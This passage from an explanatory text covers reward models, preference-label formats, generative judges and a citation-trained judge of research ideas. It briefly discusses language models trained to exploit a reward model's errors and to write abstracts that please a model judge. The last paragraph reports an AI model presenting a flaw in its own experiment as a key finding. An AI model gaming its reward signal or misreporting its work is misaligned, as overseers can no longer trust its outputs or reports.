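| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

A small model trained on comparisons had a higher average score than much larger general models that were only instructed to judge. Gemini did better than the small model in maths, where being able to solve the problem helps a judge. The general models in the table date from the first half of 2025, and their successors are far more capable.

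These scores predict results in best-of-n sampling well, but results in reinforcement learning much less well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers each model picked from 16 candidates. In 17 reinforcement learning experiments, very weak reward models gave poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different family of language models from the one being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own language model.

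Other studies also find that benchmark scores predict training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users. Its rankings correlated at only 0.37 with the rankings after reinforcement learning, and two competing benchmarks reached at most 0.14. These correlations appear to come from only six reward models, so they are very uncertain.

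One reason for the mismatch is that a benchmark counts a reward model's errors on a fixed set of answers, whereas training shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model that is wrong on 5% of pairs could do more damage than one that is wrong on 15%, if its errors are easy to exploit. Malik and colleagues cite evidence that training also depends on how much the scores vary between a language model's answers to the same question. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives them almost equal scores provides a weak training signal.

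### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative reward model writes its judgement as text instead of outputting a number. It receives two answers and names the better one, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers can ask an ordinary language model to do this, as Anthropic did using written principles to guide the judgement, or train one on comparisons.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether reasoning makes such judges better at training language models to write creatively. They first trained a judge with 32 billion weights on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the winner. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its choices, some that reasoned before answering and others that answered at once. The small judges compared pairs of stories by a language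 model in training, and the large judge rated the results.

At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the large judge on the fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched experiments, the judges that answered immediately trained the better writer. When judge and writer both had 4 billion parameters, the writer's Elo rating peaked at 961 with the judge that answered immediately and at 803 with the one that reasoned. The writer trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501. At the same stage, a writer trained with a reasoning judge that had received no training on comparisons was rated 542. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better writers than fully trained ones that were more accurate.

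The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself is harmful. The large judge was also trained by the same method as the small judges that answered without reasoning first, and it answered the same way. It may share some of their mistakes, which would favour the writers trained with those small judges. A follow-up with a different large judge was inconclusive.

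*R-Align* (2026) suggests that the quality of a judge's reasons matters. A judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, and that reason will mislead it once the answers change. On one benchmark, judges' accuracy correlated only 0.37 with the results of training. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation was 0.95. The judges included the paper's own, trained to give sound reasons.

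### Whose preferences the models learn

About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, provided the judgments used to train InstructGPT. They followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers when judging responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and most comparisons had only one labeller each. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the contractors' preferences, shaped by the researchers' own, and not human values in general. For example, the researchers told labellers to reward humility about what is known, and they suspect this is why the model hedged even on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

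The contractors were also not specialists in most of what they judged. The researchers generally told them to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, so the training data contained little specialist judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that non-experts could not reliably settle some comparisons in mathematics and programming, and that its reward models improved substantially with verified labels that followed clear guidelines.

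In the MultiPref dataset, two general crowdworkers and two screened specialists judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers, which allows a direct comparison of the two groups. Jha (2026) reanalysed the dataset in *Whose Gold?*. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two specialists, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A single specialist's label is also far from definitive, since the two specialists disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs across the whole dataset.

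Using specialists did not change the ranking of the six language models that had written the answers, because the disagreements largely averaged out. Jha calculates that the same level of disagreement would almost certainly change the order of 20 models. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the disagreements may not average out in its training. Jha expects the choice of judges to affect reward models but did not train any to test this.

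Jha tested three language models as judges, and all of them agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the specialists, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This is possibly because developers mostly train such models on crowdworkers' preferences, though Jha could not check the training data of these three. If that is the reason, replacing human labellers with a language model would reproduce the crowd's preferences even in fields where specialists judge differently.

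The analysis does not show that the specialists were right where the groups differed. Someone can check which answer is correct in mathematics or programming, but other fields may have no agreed standard to check against. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines how mental health experts judged the safety of AI answers, and attributes their disagreements to different clinical philosophies. Averaging labels from more of these experts would give a compromise that might match none of their approaches.

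## Ratings and degrees of preference used in full

People who compare answers for language-model training often record how much better the preferred answer is. For the Llama 3 models, Meta's annotators marked the better answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded comparisons at the other two.

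The standard Bradley–Terry loss ignores the degree of preference. Suppose an annotator finds A slightly better than B, and C significantly better than D. Training on only the winners treats the two pairs alike and always favours a wider score gap in both. With many judges per pair, the share of wins would show which gap is larger, but most pairs have only one judge. A graded comparison can partly replace the missing votes. Ties are also useful because they suggest that two scores should be close.

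### One pair under five losses

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects three common ways to use the degree of preference and proposes another. To compare them, suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5, and an annotator calls A "slightly better". The score gap d is 1, and the ordinary loss is −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31.

**A required margin.** Meta tried this for Llama 2:

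loss = −log σ(d − m)

The margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". In the example, the score gap is 1 and the annotator said "slightly better", so the loss is −log σ(1 − 1) ≈ 0.69. A gap of 2 would reduce it to 0.31. If the annotator had said "significantly better", the loss at a gap of 1 would be 2.13.

**A scaled loss.** The HelpSteer2 dataset's developers multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference, so the strongest preferences count three times. The loss for the example stays at 0.31, but it would be 0.94 if the response had been rated "significantly better".

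**A soft label.** Here the annotator's answer becomes a probability p that A is better:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Apple's researchers used this form, with typical p values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four levels. At a gap of d = 1, "slightly better" gives a loss of 0.75 × 0.31 + 0.25 × 1.31 ≈ 0.56. The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p, as with the language-model probabilities that Bai and colleagues used, so the best gap is 1.10 for "slightly better" and 2.94 for "significantly better".

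**Ordered cut-points.** Afsharrad and colleagues apply the cut-point model for single items to the gap between two items. If c₁ is the gap at which annotators move from "about the same" to "slightly better", and c₂ the gap at which they move on to "better", then

P(slightly better) = σ(c₂ − d) − σ(c₁ − d)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the cut-points are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with mirror images at −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 for the cases where B is better. A gap of 1 then gives "slightly better" a probability of σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 24%, and a loss of 1.41. "About the same" and "better" each get 20%, "significantly better" gets 18%, and the three labels that favour B share the remaining 18%.

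The table shows how fast each loss falls as the gap widens, which determines how strongly the loss changes the scores. A negative number means that training narrows the gap. The sizes of the losses are not very informative because the losses are on different scales.

| Method | "Slightly better", gap of 1 | "Significantly better", gap of 1 | "Slightly better", gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
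| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Scaled loss | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Ordered cut-points | 0.00 | 0.82 | −0.74 |

Margins and scaled losses make strong preferences count for more, but they never penalize a gap between two scores for being too wide. Soft labels and cut-points add that penalty, so a rating of "slightly better" also becomes evidence that A does not score far above B.

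### What "slightly better" should mean

Liu and colleagues justify equating "slightly better" with a soft label of 75% by assuming that, averaged over annotators, the label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. An individual annotator can be far off as long as the errors cancel. They compare this to a weight-judging competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, where 787 people's guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. To make the assumption more plausible, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

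Under this assumption, finer labels contain less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A winner-only label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.8 and its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also choose a tie, worth 0.5, they could produce the same mean by choosing A 60% of the time and a tie 40%, which cuts the variance to 0.06. With further labels worth 0.25 and 0.75, the variance could fall to 0.01.

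Liu and colleagues prove a related result about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. If each label in a finer scheme is the average of the coarser labels it could stand for, training on the finer labels never gives higher complexity than training on the coarser ones. The guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data is therefore at least as strong. It is weakest for winner-only labels and strongest for labels that give the exact population share.

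The assumption treats the strength of a preference as a measure of how many people share it, but nearly everyone can share a weak preference. If two answers differ only by one spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the correct one, but only slightly. An annotator who calls it "slightly better" then contributes a label of 0.75, although the true share of people who prefer it is close to 1. Errors in the labels also won't cancel out if most annotators avoid the ends of the scale.

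The experiments could not test how people use the scale, because Liu and colleagues simulated the graded labels. They took a large reward model's probabilities as the truth and drew labels that satisfied the assumption exactly. They then trained two small reward models and measured accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion weights | Gemma, 2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
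| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. Every version scored 93% to 94% on new pairs from the training dataset. With a different loss, which stops widening the gap between two responses' scores once it reaches a fixed size, going from two levels of preference to five added only 0.8 points for the Llama model on RewardBench.

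In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend between 0% and 75% ties, although it collapsed when every pair was a tie. A tie was therefore about as useful as a comparison with a winner, so discarding ties wastes data.

### Learning the cut-points from people's labels

Afsharrad and colleagues used real graded comparisons from HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, where people chose among seven levels of preference. Their method learns the cut-points together with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how much more "significantly better" means than "slightly better".

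If every gap falls between the right cut-points, the scores and cut-points can grow together without limit, much as Bradley–Terry scores can when one item always wins. The researchers therefore penalize the squared cut-points, which also limits the scores.

The version with mirror-image cut-points worked best. The table compares it with the three older methods by average accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent. All the language models had 7 or 8 billion weights.

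| Model and data | Margin | Scaled loss | Soft label | Cut-points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

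Cut-points average 78.5% across the six rows, compared with 76.8% for scaled losses, the next best method. Cut-points also scored highest in four of six tests on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. But each result comes from a single training run, and the best of the older methods changes from row to row, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The researchers compared using the degree of preference with ignoring it only for Llama trained on HelpSteer2, and the table doesn't include that comparison. The winner-only model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the cut-point model made 282. When wrong, the winner-only model scored the worse answer higher by 3.83 on average, and the cut-point model by 0.50. Large errors can do a lot of damage when a developer trains a language model against the score. But part of the drop in the average gap may be due to the penalty, which shrinks correct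 gaps as well as wrong ones.

The cut-point model can also predict how strongly people will prefer an answer. On 448 new HelpSteer2 comparisons, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The older models, with cut-points fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. On HelpSteer3, the cut-point model reached about 55% and 85%.

To imitate annotators who use the scale differently, the researchers moved labels by one level. Even when they moved every label, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, because the learned cut-points adjusted to the change. But the model has only one set of cut-points for all annotators. If one annotator says "significantly better" where another says "slightly better", the cut-points can only be a compromise between the two.

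### A rating as a comparison with an imaginary item

Graded comparisons still leave the zero point of the scores arbitrary, and many projects already have ratings of single items. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of data in a model called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings). SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison between the rated item and an imaginary item whose score, s₀, it learns.

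For a comparison of A with B, let r be the judge's answer, positive if A is better and larger for a stronger preference. For a rating of A, let t be the grade, positive if favourable. Then

P(r) ∝ f(r) × e^(r(s(A) − s(B)))

P(t) ∝ g(t) × e^(t(s(A) − s₀))

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to the right-hand side and add up to 1. The functions f and g give the chance of each answer when the two scores are equal. If the only possible answers are +½ and −½, and they are equally likely when the scores are equal, both lines become the Bradley–Terry formula.

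If the same two answers, A and B, score 1.5 and 0.5, and s₀ is 1, a judge prefers A to B with probability σ(1) ≈ 73%, gives A a thumbs-up with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 62%, and gives B one with probability σ(−0.5) ≈ 38%. The imaginary item's score is the cut-point between favourable and unfavourable ratings, so an answer that scores above it is more likely than not to get a thumbs-up. On a scale with more than two grades, SCoRa treats the grades as numbers whose spacing the researcher sets, whereas the ordered cut-point model learns the boundaries between grades.

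To fit the scores, the researchers minimise the total loss over both kinds of answer, plus a penalty on the squares of the scores and of s₀. They prove several guarantees:

- There is exactly one best set of scores.
- Changing a judge's answer in A's favour never reduces A's lead over B, and raising A's rating never lowers its score relative to s₀.
- A new answer moves the gap towards what the judge reported. If the model expected A to win by a lot and the judge reports a narrow win, the gap shrinks.
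- Adding, removing or changing one answer can move the scores only by a limited amount, provided that answers have a maximum size. A stronger penalty tightens the limit.

The last guarantee protects against a few careless or malicious answers. None of the guarantees shows that the scores are right, because a model can meet them and still make wrong assumptions about how people answer.

### When a mixture works best

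In initial simulations with 100 items, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split of the two recovered the true scores about equally well when costs were equal and pairs were chosen at random.

Fageot and colleagues then changed the task to resemble a recommendation system, where the order of the best items matters most. They drew the true scores from a distribution in which a few items score far above the rest, and gave errors on high-scoring items much more weight. They assumed that a comparison took three or eight times as much effort as a rating. The simulated judge rated items first, and the program used those ratings to choose pairs that probably contained top items.

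A mixture of ratings and comparisons now did better than either alone. The largest gain came when answers were yes-or-no, each comparison used 8 units of a 100,000-unit budget, and the model was also given which of five groups each item belonged to. The weighted correlation with the true scores was then about 0.6 for ratings or comparisons alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Any split that gave at least 10% of the budget to each did about equally well.

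Thumbs-up ratings do a poor job of separating the best items because nearly all of those items' ratings are favourable. An item 5 points above s₀ gets a thumbs-up 99.3% of the time, and an item 8 points above gets one 99.97% of the time. Telling the two apart by their ratings takes hundreds of answers, whereas a judge who compares them directly picks the better one 95% of the time. Comparisons alone were inefficient because the program had no ratings to guide its choice of pairs, so it picked them at random and spent most of its budget on items that didn't matter. Part of the benefit of combining ratings with comparisons therefore comes from choosing pairs well.

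The largest budget is also far beyond what an expert could provide. Used entirely for ratings, it would amount to 1,000 ratings of each item, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to collect several independent ratings of one item from the same person. But with finer-grained answers, a mixture also performed best with budgets of 500 to 1,500 units.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a program for finding the best few items among many, such as job applicants, on a small budget. The program asks for one thumbs-up rating or comparison at a time. It chooses the question expected to most reduce serious mistakes near the boundary between chosen and rejected items, relative to the question's cost. Early ratings are meant to give a rough picture, and later comparisons to order the contenders. In simulations, the program beat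 the few existing methods.

They also describe their initial mistake of having the program choose questions that reduced uncertainty of any kind. This leads to too many ratings, because a rating gives information about the average quality of all the items, which a comparison can't do. That information doesn't help identify the best items, since raising or lowering every score together doesn't change which ones are best.

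### Which to ask for

The simulations assume how noisy each kind of answer is and how much effort it takes, so they can't show which is better with real people. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured both with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Across a variety of tasks, comparisons were less noisy per answer and typically faster. But a comparison usually carries less information than a number, so they conclude that comparisons give more accurate scores only when their noise is low enough.

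*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later paper from the same group, shows in experiments that ratings and comparisons contain different kinds of noise. Someone who sees two items together may notice a difference that separate ratings would miss. The paper points out that ratings are therefore not necessarily as useful as comparisons, even though anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher.

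In some experiments of this kind, different people do the comparing and the rating. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes one in which each worker either compared pairs of taglines or rated individual taglines from 0 to 10. This design can show which method works better on average, but not whether a person's ratings contradict their own comparisons.

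In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the same experts rated and compared paintings, so differences between judges or items cannot explain why they agreed more when comparing. When the researchers turned each expert's answers into a full ranking, the rankings from comparisons agreed more closely than those from ratings in 14 of 15 combinations of genre and quality. This advantage remained when the numbers of ratings and comparisons were equal. Two ways of converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.28 points on average without the ratings that anchored the scale, and by 0.16 with them.

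Labeling time matters as well as agreement when planning a project. When White and colleagues gave people equal time for rating and for comparing, robots trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on the comparisons, or better.

Fageot and colleagues know of only one paper that argues for ratings, *Your 2 is my 1, your 3 is my 9* (Wang and Shah, 2019). It challenges the belief that, when judges use a scale in unknown and arbitrary ways, only the order of each judge's ratings is useful. Suppose two examiners each mark one of two essays, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Their rankings contain no information because each examiner has seen only one essay, but their marks still contain some.

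Suppose the first examiner would give A 9 and B 8, while the stricter second would give A 4 and B 2. If the first marks A and the second marks B, the marks are 9 for A and 2 for B. If they swap essays, the marks are 4 for A and 8 for B. Always picking the essay with the higher mark is right half the time, no better than guessing. A better rule picks that essay with a probability of 50% plus 5 percentage points for each point of difference. It chooses A 85% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, or 57.5% on average. This rule beats guessing for any two examiners who would each give the better essay a higher mark, because any lead the better essay has under one assignment is then larger than any lead the worse essay has under the other.

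This shows that ratings contain information beyond the rankings, so reducing existing ratings to an order needs a good reason. It is a weaker argument for collecting ratings, because if one of these examiners had read both essays, that examiner would have put them in the right order every time with the same number of readings.

### When ratings and choices conflict

Ratings of language-model answers can imply different preferences than direct comparisons do. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. The choices implied by the ratings matched the direct choices on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. About 33% would match by chance, given how often each method produced a tie or a winner.

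Most of the mismatches involve a tie. On 27.5% of pairs, the ratings were equal but the direct choice had a winner, and on 17.5% the ratings differed but the direct choice was a tie. The two methods gave opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of those where both gave a winner.

It is unclear how much of this conflict comes from the method. Zhao and colleagues say the same annotators gave both kinds of feedback, but Bansal and colleagues refer to "the annotators responsible for rankings" when they explain one conflict, which suggests that different people sometimes did the two tasks. People also disagreed a good deal within each method. One person's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, enough to reverse many close pairs. Conflicts were also more common when the answers seemed close in quality. A better test would have each person do both tasks twice,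 to show whether they contradict themselves more often across methods than within one.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them. They write in their abstract that people rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. In the example they discuss in detail, however, people preferred the denser answer when comparing and marked it down when rating. People's explanations may account for individual conflicts between ratings and comparisons, but they don't show a consistent pattern.

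The evaluation method also affected which reward model looked better. Training on comparisons had an advantage only when people judged answers by comparing them. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the chosen answers against those of a reference model. When people compared answers directly, the win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated answers instead, the gains over using no reward model were 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons, a difference too small to mean much with 553 questions.

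In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on business decisions, the same participants scored answers against a rubric, filled in a checklist and ranked the answers by preference. All three resulting rankings were positively correlated. This is more reassuring, but there could still be many conflicts, as there were in Bansal and colleagues' data, where ratings and choices also matched more often than chance. The ten harshest and ten most lenient evaluators in *EuroExec* ranked the language models in the same order, even though they differed in how readily they accepted an answer as a solution.

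## Learning to judge research ideas

Experienced scientists can often tell which research ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) call this scientific taste and define it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. Collecting enough expert comparisons to teach it would be expensive, so they used existing citation counts instead. They trained one language model to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used its choices to train a second model to propose ideas.

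### From citation counts to pairs

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and papers in some fields collect more than in others. Tong and colleagues therefore took 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, paired papers from the same subfield with similar publication dates, and recorded the more-cited paper as the winner. They kept a pair only if the two counts differed by at least 8 and

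(higher count − lower count) / higher count ≥ 0.3

Counts of 20 and 12 pass both tests, since they differ by 8, or 40% of the higher count. Counts of 100 and 80 fail the second test because they differ by only 20%. This procedure gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

Some of these labels reflect luck. If two equally good papers each have an expected count of 20 citations and their actual counts vary at random, the gap will be large enough to enter the training data about one time in five. The labels also ignore the size of the gap, so a pair with 1,000 and 500 citations is labeled the same way as a pair with 20 and 12.

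A more basic problem is that nobody made these comparisons. When Tesauro recorded a backgammon expert's move, the expert could have chosen any of the rejected positions, but a scientist who cites one paper in a pair may never have seen the other, and may be citing the first to criticise it. Tong and colleagues defend the method by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought the shared verdict of competent critics could set a standard of taste. Citations are at best an indirect record of such a verdict, and they pool the choices of scientists whose tastes differ.

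### Training a model to reason and then choose

The judge, which Tong and colleagues call Scientific Judge, receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers. It writes out its reasoning and then answers A or B. In training, it answers each pair eight times, and each answer earns 1 if it names the more-cited paper and 0 if not. The algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

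adjusted reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a value of about +0.58, and each wrong one gets about −1.73. Training makes answers with positive values more likely. The model learns nothing from a pair it gets right all eight times.

The reward depends only on the final letter, so training favours whatever reasoning tends to lead to the right letter. In one example, the judge compared two papers from July 2025, one on an algorithm for training language models and one on generating training data. It considered their dates, topics, practical relevance and "citation momentum", and correctly chose the algorithm paper on the grounds that methods for generating data change quickly. This reasoning is about how the papers will be received, and only partly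 about how good they are.

Unlike Tesauro's paired network, Scientific Judge processes both papers together, so its answer can depend on which comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore test each pair in both orders and count a success only if both answers are right. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and always choosing the first paper would succeed on none.

The table shows the share of successes for a version of Qwen3, an openly available language model, with 30 billion weights.

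| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The test pairs are easier than the training pairs. In the main test, the citation counts of the two papers in each pair differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count, so the test does not measure how well the judge separates papers with similar counts.

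OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for this task, scored 81.6% on the main test. The 1.1-point gap between it and the trained judge could easily be chance, since the test had only 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, and the trained judge did better in mathematics and physics. The result shows that a fairly small model can match a leading general model of early 2026 at this task, but it doesn't show that the smaller model has better taste.

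The swap rule also makes the gains from training harder to interpret. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion weights, succeeded on 5.3% of pairs before training, far below the rate for coin tosses. It must often have chosen by the order of the papers or failed to give a usable answer. Training raised its score to 61.9%, and much of that gain probably came from answering consistently. Greater consistency could also explain a smaller part of the 13-point gain for the model with 30 billion weights.

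Memory is a less likely explanation for the judge's improvement. A language model may have learned from its training text that a well-known older paper became influential. But the papers from September to December 2025 appeared after the Qwen3 models were released, and the judge improved about as much on those as on older papers.

### What the matching removes

Pairing papers within a subfield removes most of the difference in citation rates between fields, and pairing them by date removes much of the advantage older papers have. The 2025 test is stricter about age because both papers in a pair come from the same month. The judge did as well on that test as on the main one, so it does not depend on picking the older paper.

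A judge could beat chance by knowing only which topics in a subfield, such as machine learning, are fashionable. Suppose half of the pairs set a fashionable topic against a neglected one, and the fashionable paper wins 90% of the time. Such a judge would be right on 90% of those pairs and 50% of the others, or 70% overall. To test for this, Tong and colleagues built 245 pairs in which a language model's numerical representations of the two abstracts were similar. This removes only broad differences in topic, because one paper may still use a newly popular technique that the other doesn't.

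**Fame.** Papers by famous groups may collect more citations than equally good papers by other groups. Scientific Judge isn't given the authors' names, but if famous groups favour certain topics or ways of writing, it can learn to score those higher. Tong and colleagues therefore tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer science professor as an author. The other authors could differ, so one paper might still have had a more famous co-author.

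On these two tests, training improved the judges with 4 billion and 30 billion weights by 8.3 to 11.8 points. The larger model had gained 13.0 points on the main test, so it kept most of its improvement. The smaller model had gained 19.2 points and lost more than a third of that, perhaps because it had relied more on topic or fame. The controls apply only to the tests, so the training pairs still reward any topic or style that attracts citations.

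**Timing.** Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. They counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. The test therefore measures early reception, although they define taste in terms of long-term impact. Early citations can also lead to more citations, because scientists find papers through other papers' reference lists.

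The peer-review scores are the best evidence that the judge learned something other than popularity, since reviewers read papers and assess their merits. Tong and colleagues took the scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used only submissions in the top and bottom tenth by average score, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most. The judge can therefore tell papers that reviewers clearly liked from papers they clearly disliked, though the untrained model already did this for 76.8% of pairs. Online attention is weaker evidence of taste, because fame and popular appeal affect it at least as much as they affect citations.

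Training also carried over between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the larger model only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Some of what makes a paper attract citations seems to be shared across sciences, although training may also have made the model's answers more consistent, which would help in any field.

### Win rate as a reward

The second model, Scientific Thinker, receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. For example, given a paper on the limits of a common method for training language models, it generated a proposal to reward a model for exploring unusual but promising lines of reasoning.

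Tong and colleagues considered it too hard to score a single idea, because no universal criterion exists. They instead had the model write eight ideas for each paper and used a version of Scientific Judge with 4 billion weights to compare every idea with every other. This takes 28 comparisons, and

reward = number of wins / 7

An idea that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7 ≈ 0.71. In a round-robin like this, ranking the ideas by wins gives the same order as ranking them by fitted Bradley–Terry scores. If the judge's choices form a cycle, the ideas in it split the wins among themselves, so training still works.

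Each comparison has exactly one winner, so the eight rewards always average 0.5, regardless of the ideas' quality. The rewards therefore indicate which of the model's ideas to encourage, but their average doesn't rise if the ideas improve during training, so measuring improvement requires a separate test.

Tong and colleagues compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training, using 200 papers from the training period and 200 later ones. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the trained version's ideas won on 81.5% of the first set and 83.0% of the second.

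Most of this improvement did not depend on citations. When an ordinary language model of the same size replaced Scientific Judge in training, the resulting model still won 73.0% on the first set and 70.5% on the second. Since 50% would mean no improvement, training on citations accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points gained on the first set and 12.5 of the 33 on the second. The rest may come from better ideas, or from abstracts written in a style that language models rate highly.

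### Ideas that only models judged

Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) judged the proposed ideas in these tests by voting on each pair, and no scientist judged any of them. The models had the same instructions as Scientific Judge had during training, which were to choose which of two papers would get more citations if both appeared at the same time. The tests therefore used the same question and the same kind of judge as the training. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues accept that the test may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

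Tong and colleagues defend judging by the three models' majority vote by reporting that it picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of their benchmark's pairs. The vote may be less reliable on Scientific Thinker's abstracts, because they were optimised to please a language model and the scientists' finished papers in the benchmark were not. Other cases of over-optimisation show the same problem. Tong and colleagues also compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with ideas from the three judges, and Scientific Thinker won 54.2% of these contests on average. That figure would be too low if the judges preferred their own ideas.

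A much larger study gives a reason to doubt such votes. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. The 6,749 who took part rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and whether they would favour adopting it. Language models used as judges agreed only weakly with these ratings, and telling a model to act as a scientist or giving it related papers helped little.

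Evans also trained a reward model with 14 billion weights on the scientists' ratings. It beat leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. A fairly small model can therefore learn something from scientists' ratings that general models do not provide by default. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued probability over novelty, so a model trained on their ratings may undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

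Newer models also fall short in tests at the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from the group's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round of the Epoch tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra reported a flaw in its own pilot experiment as a key finding about the models it was testing. It had limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. The models Epoch evaluated could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, and they generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that required judgement.

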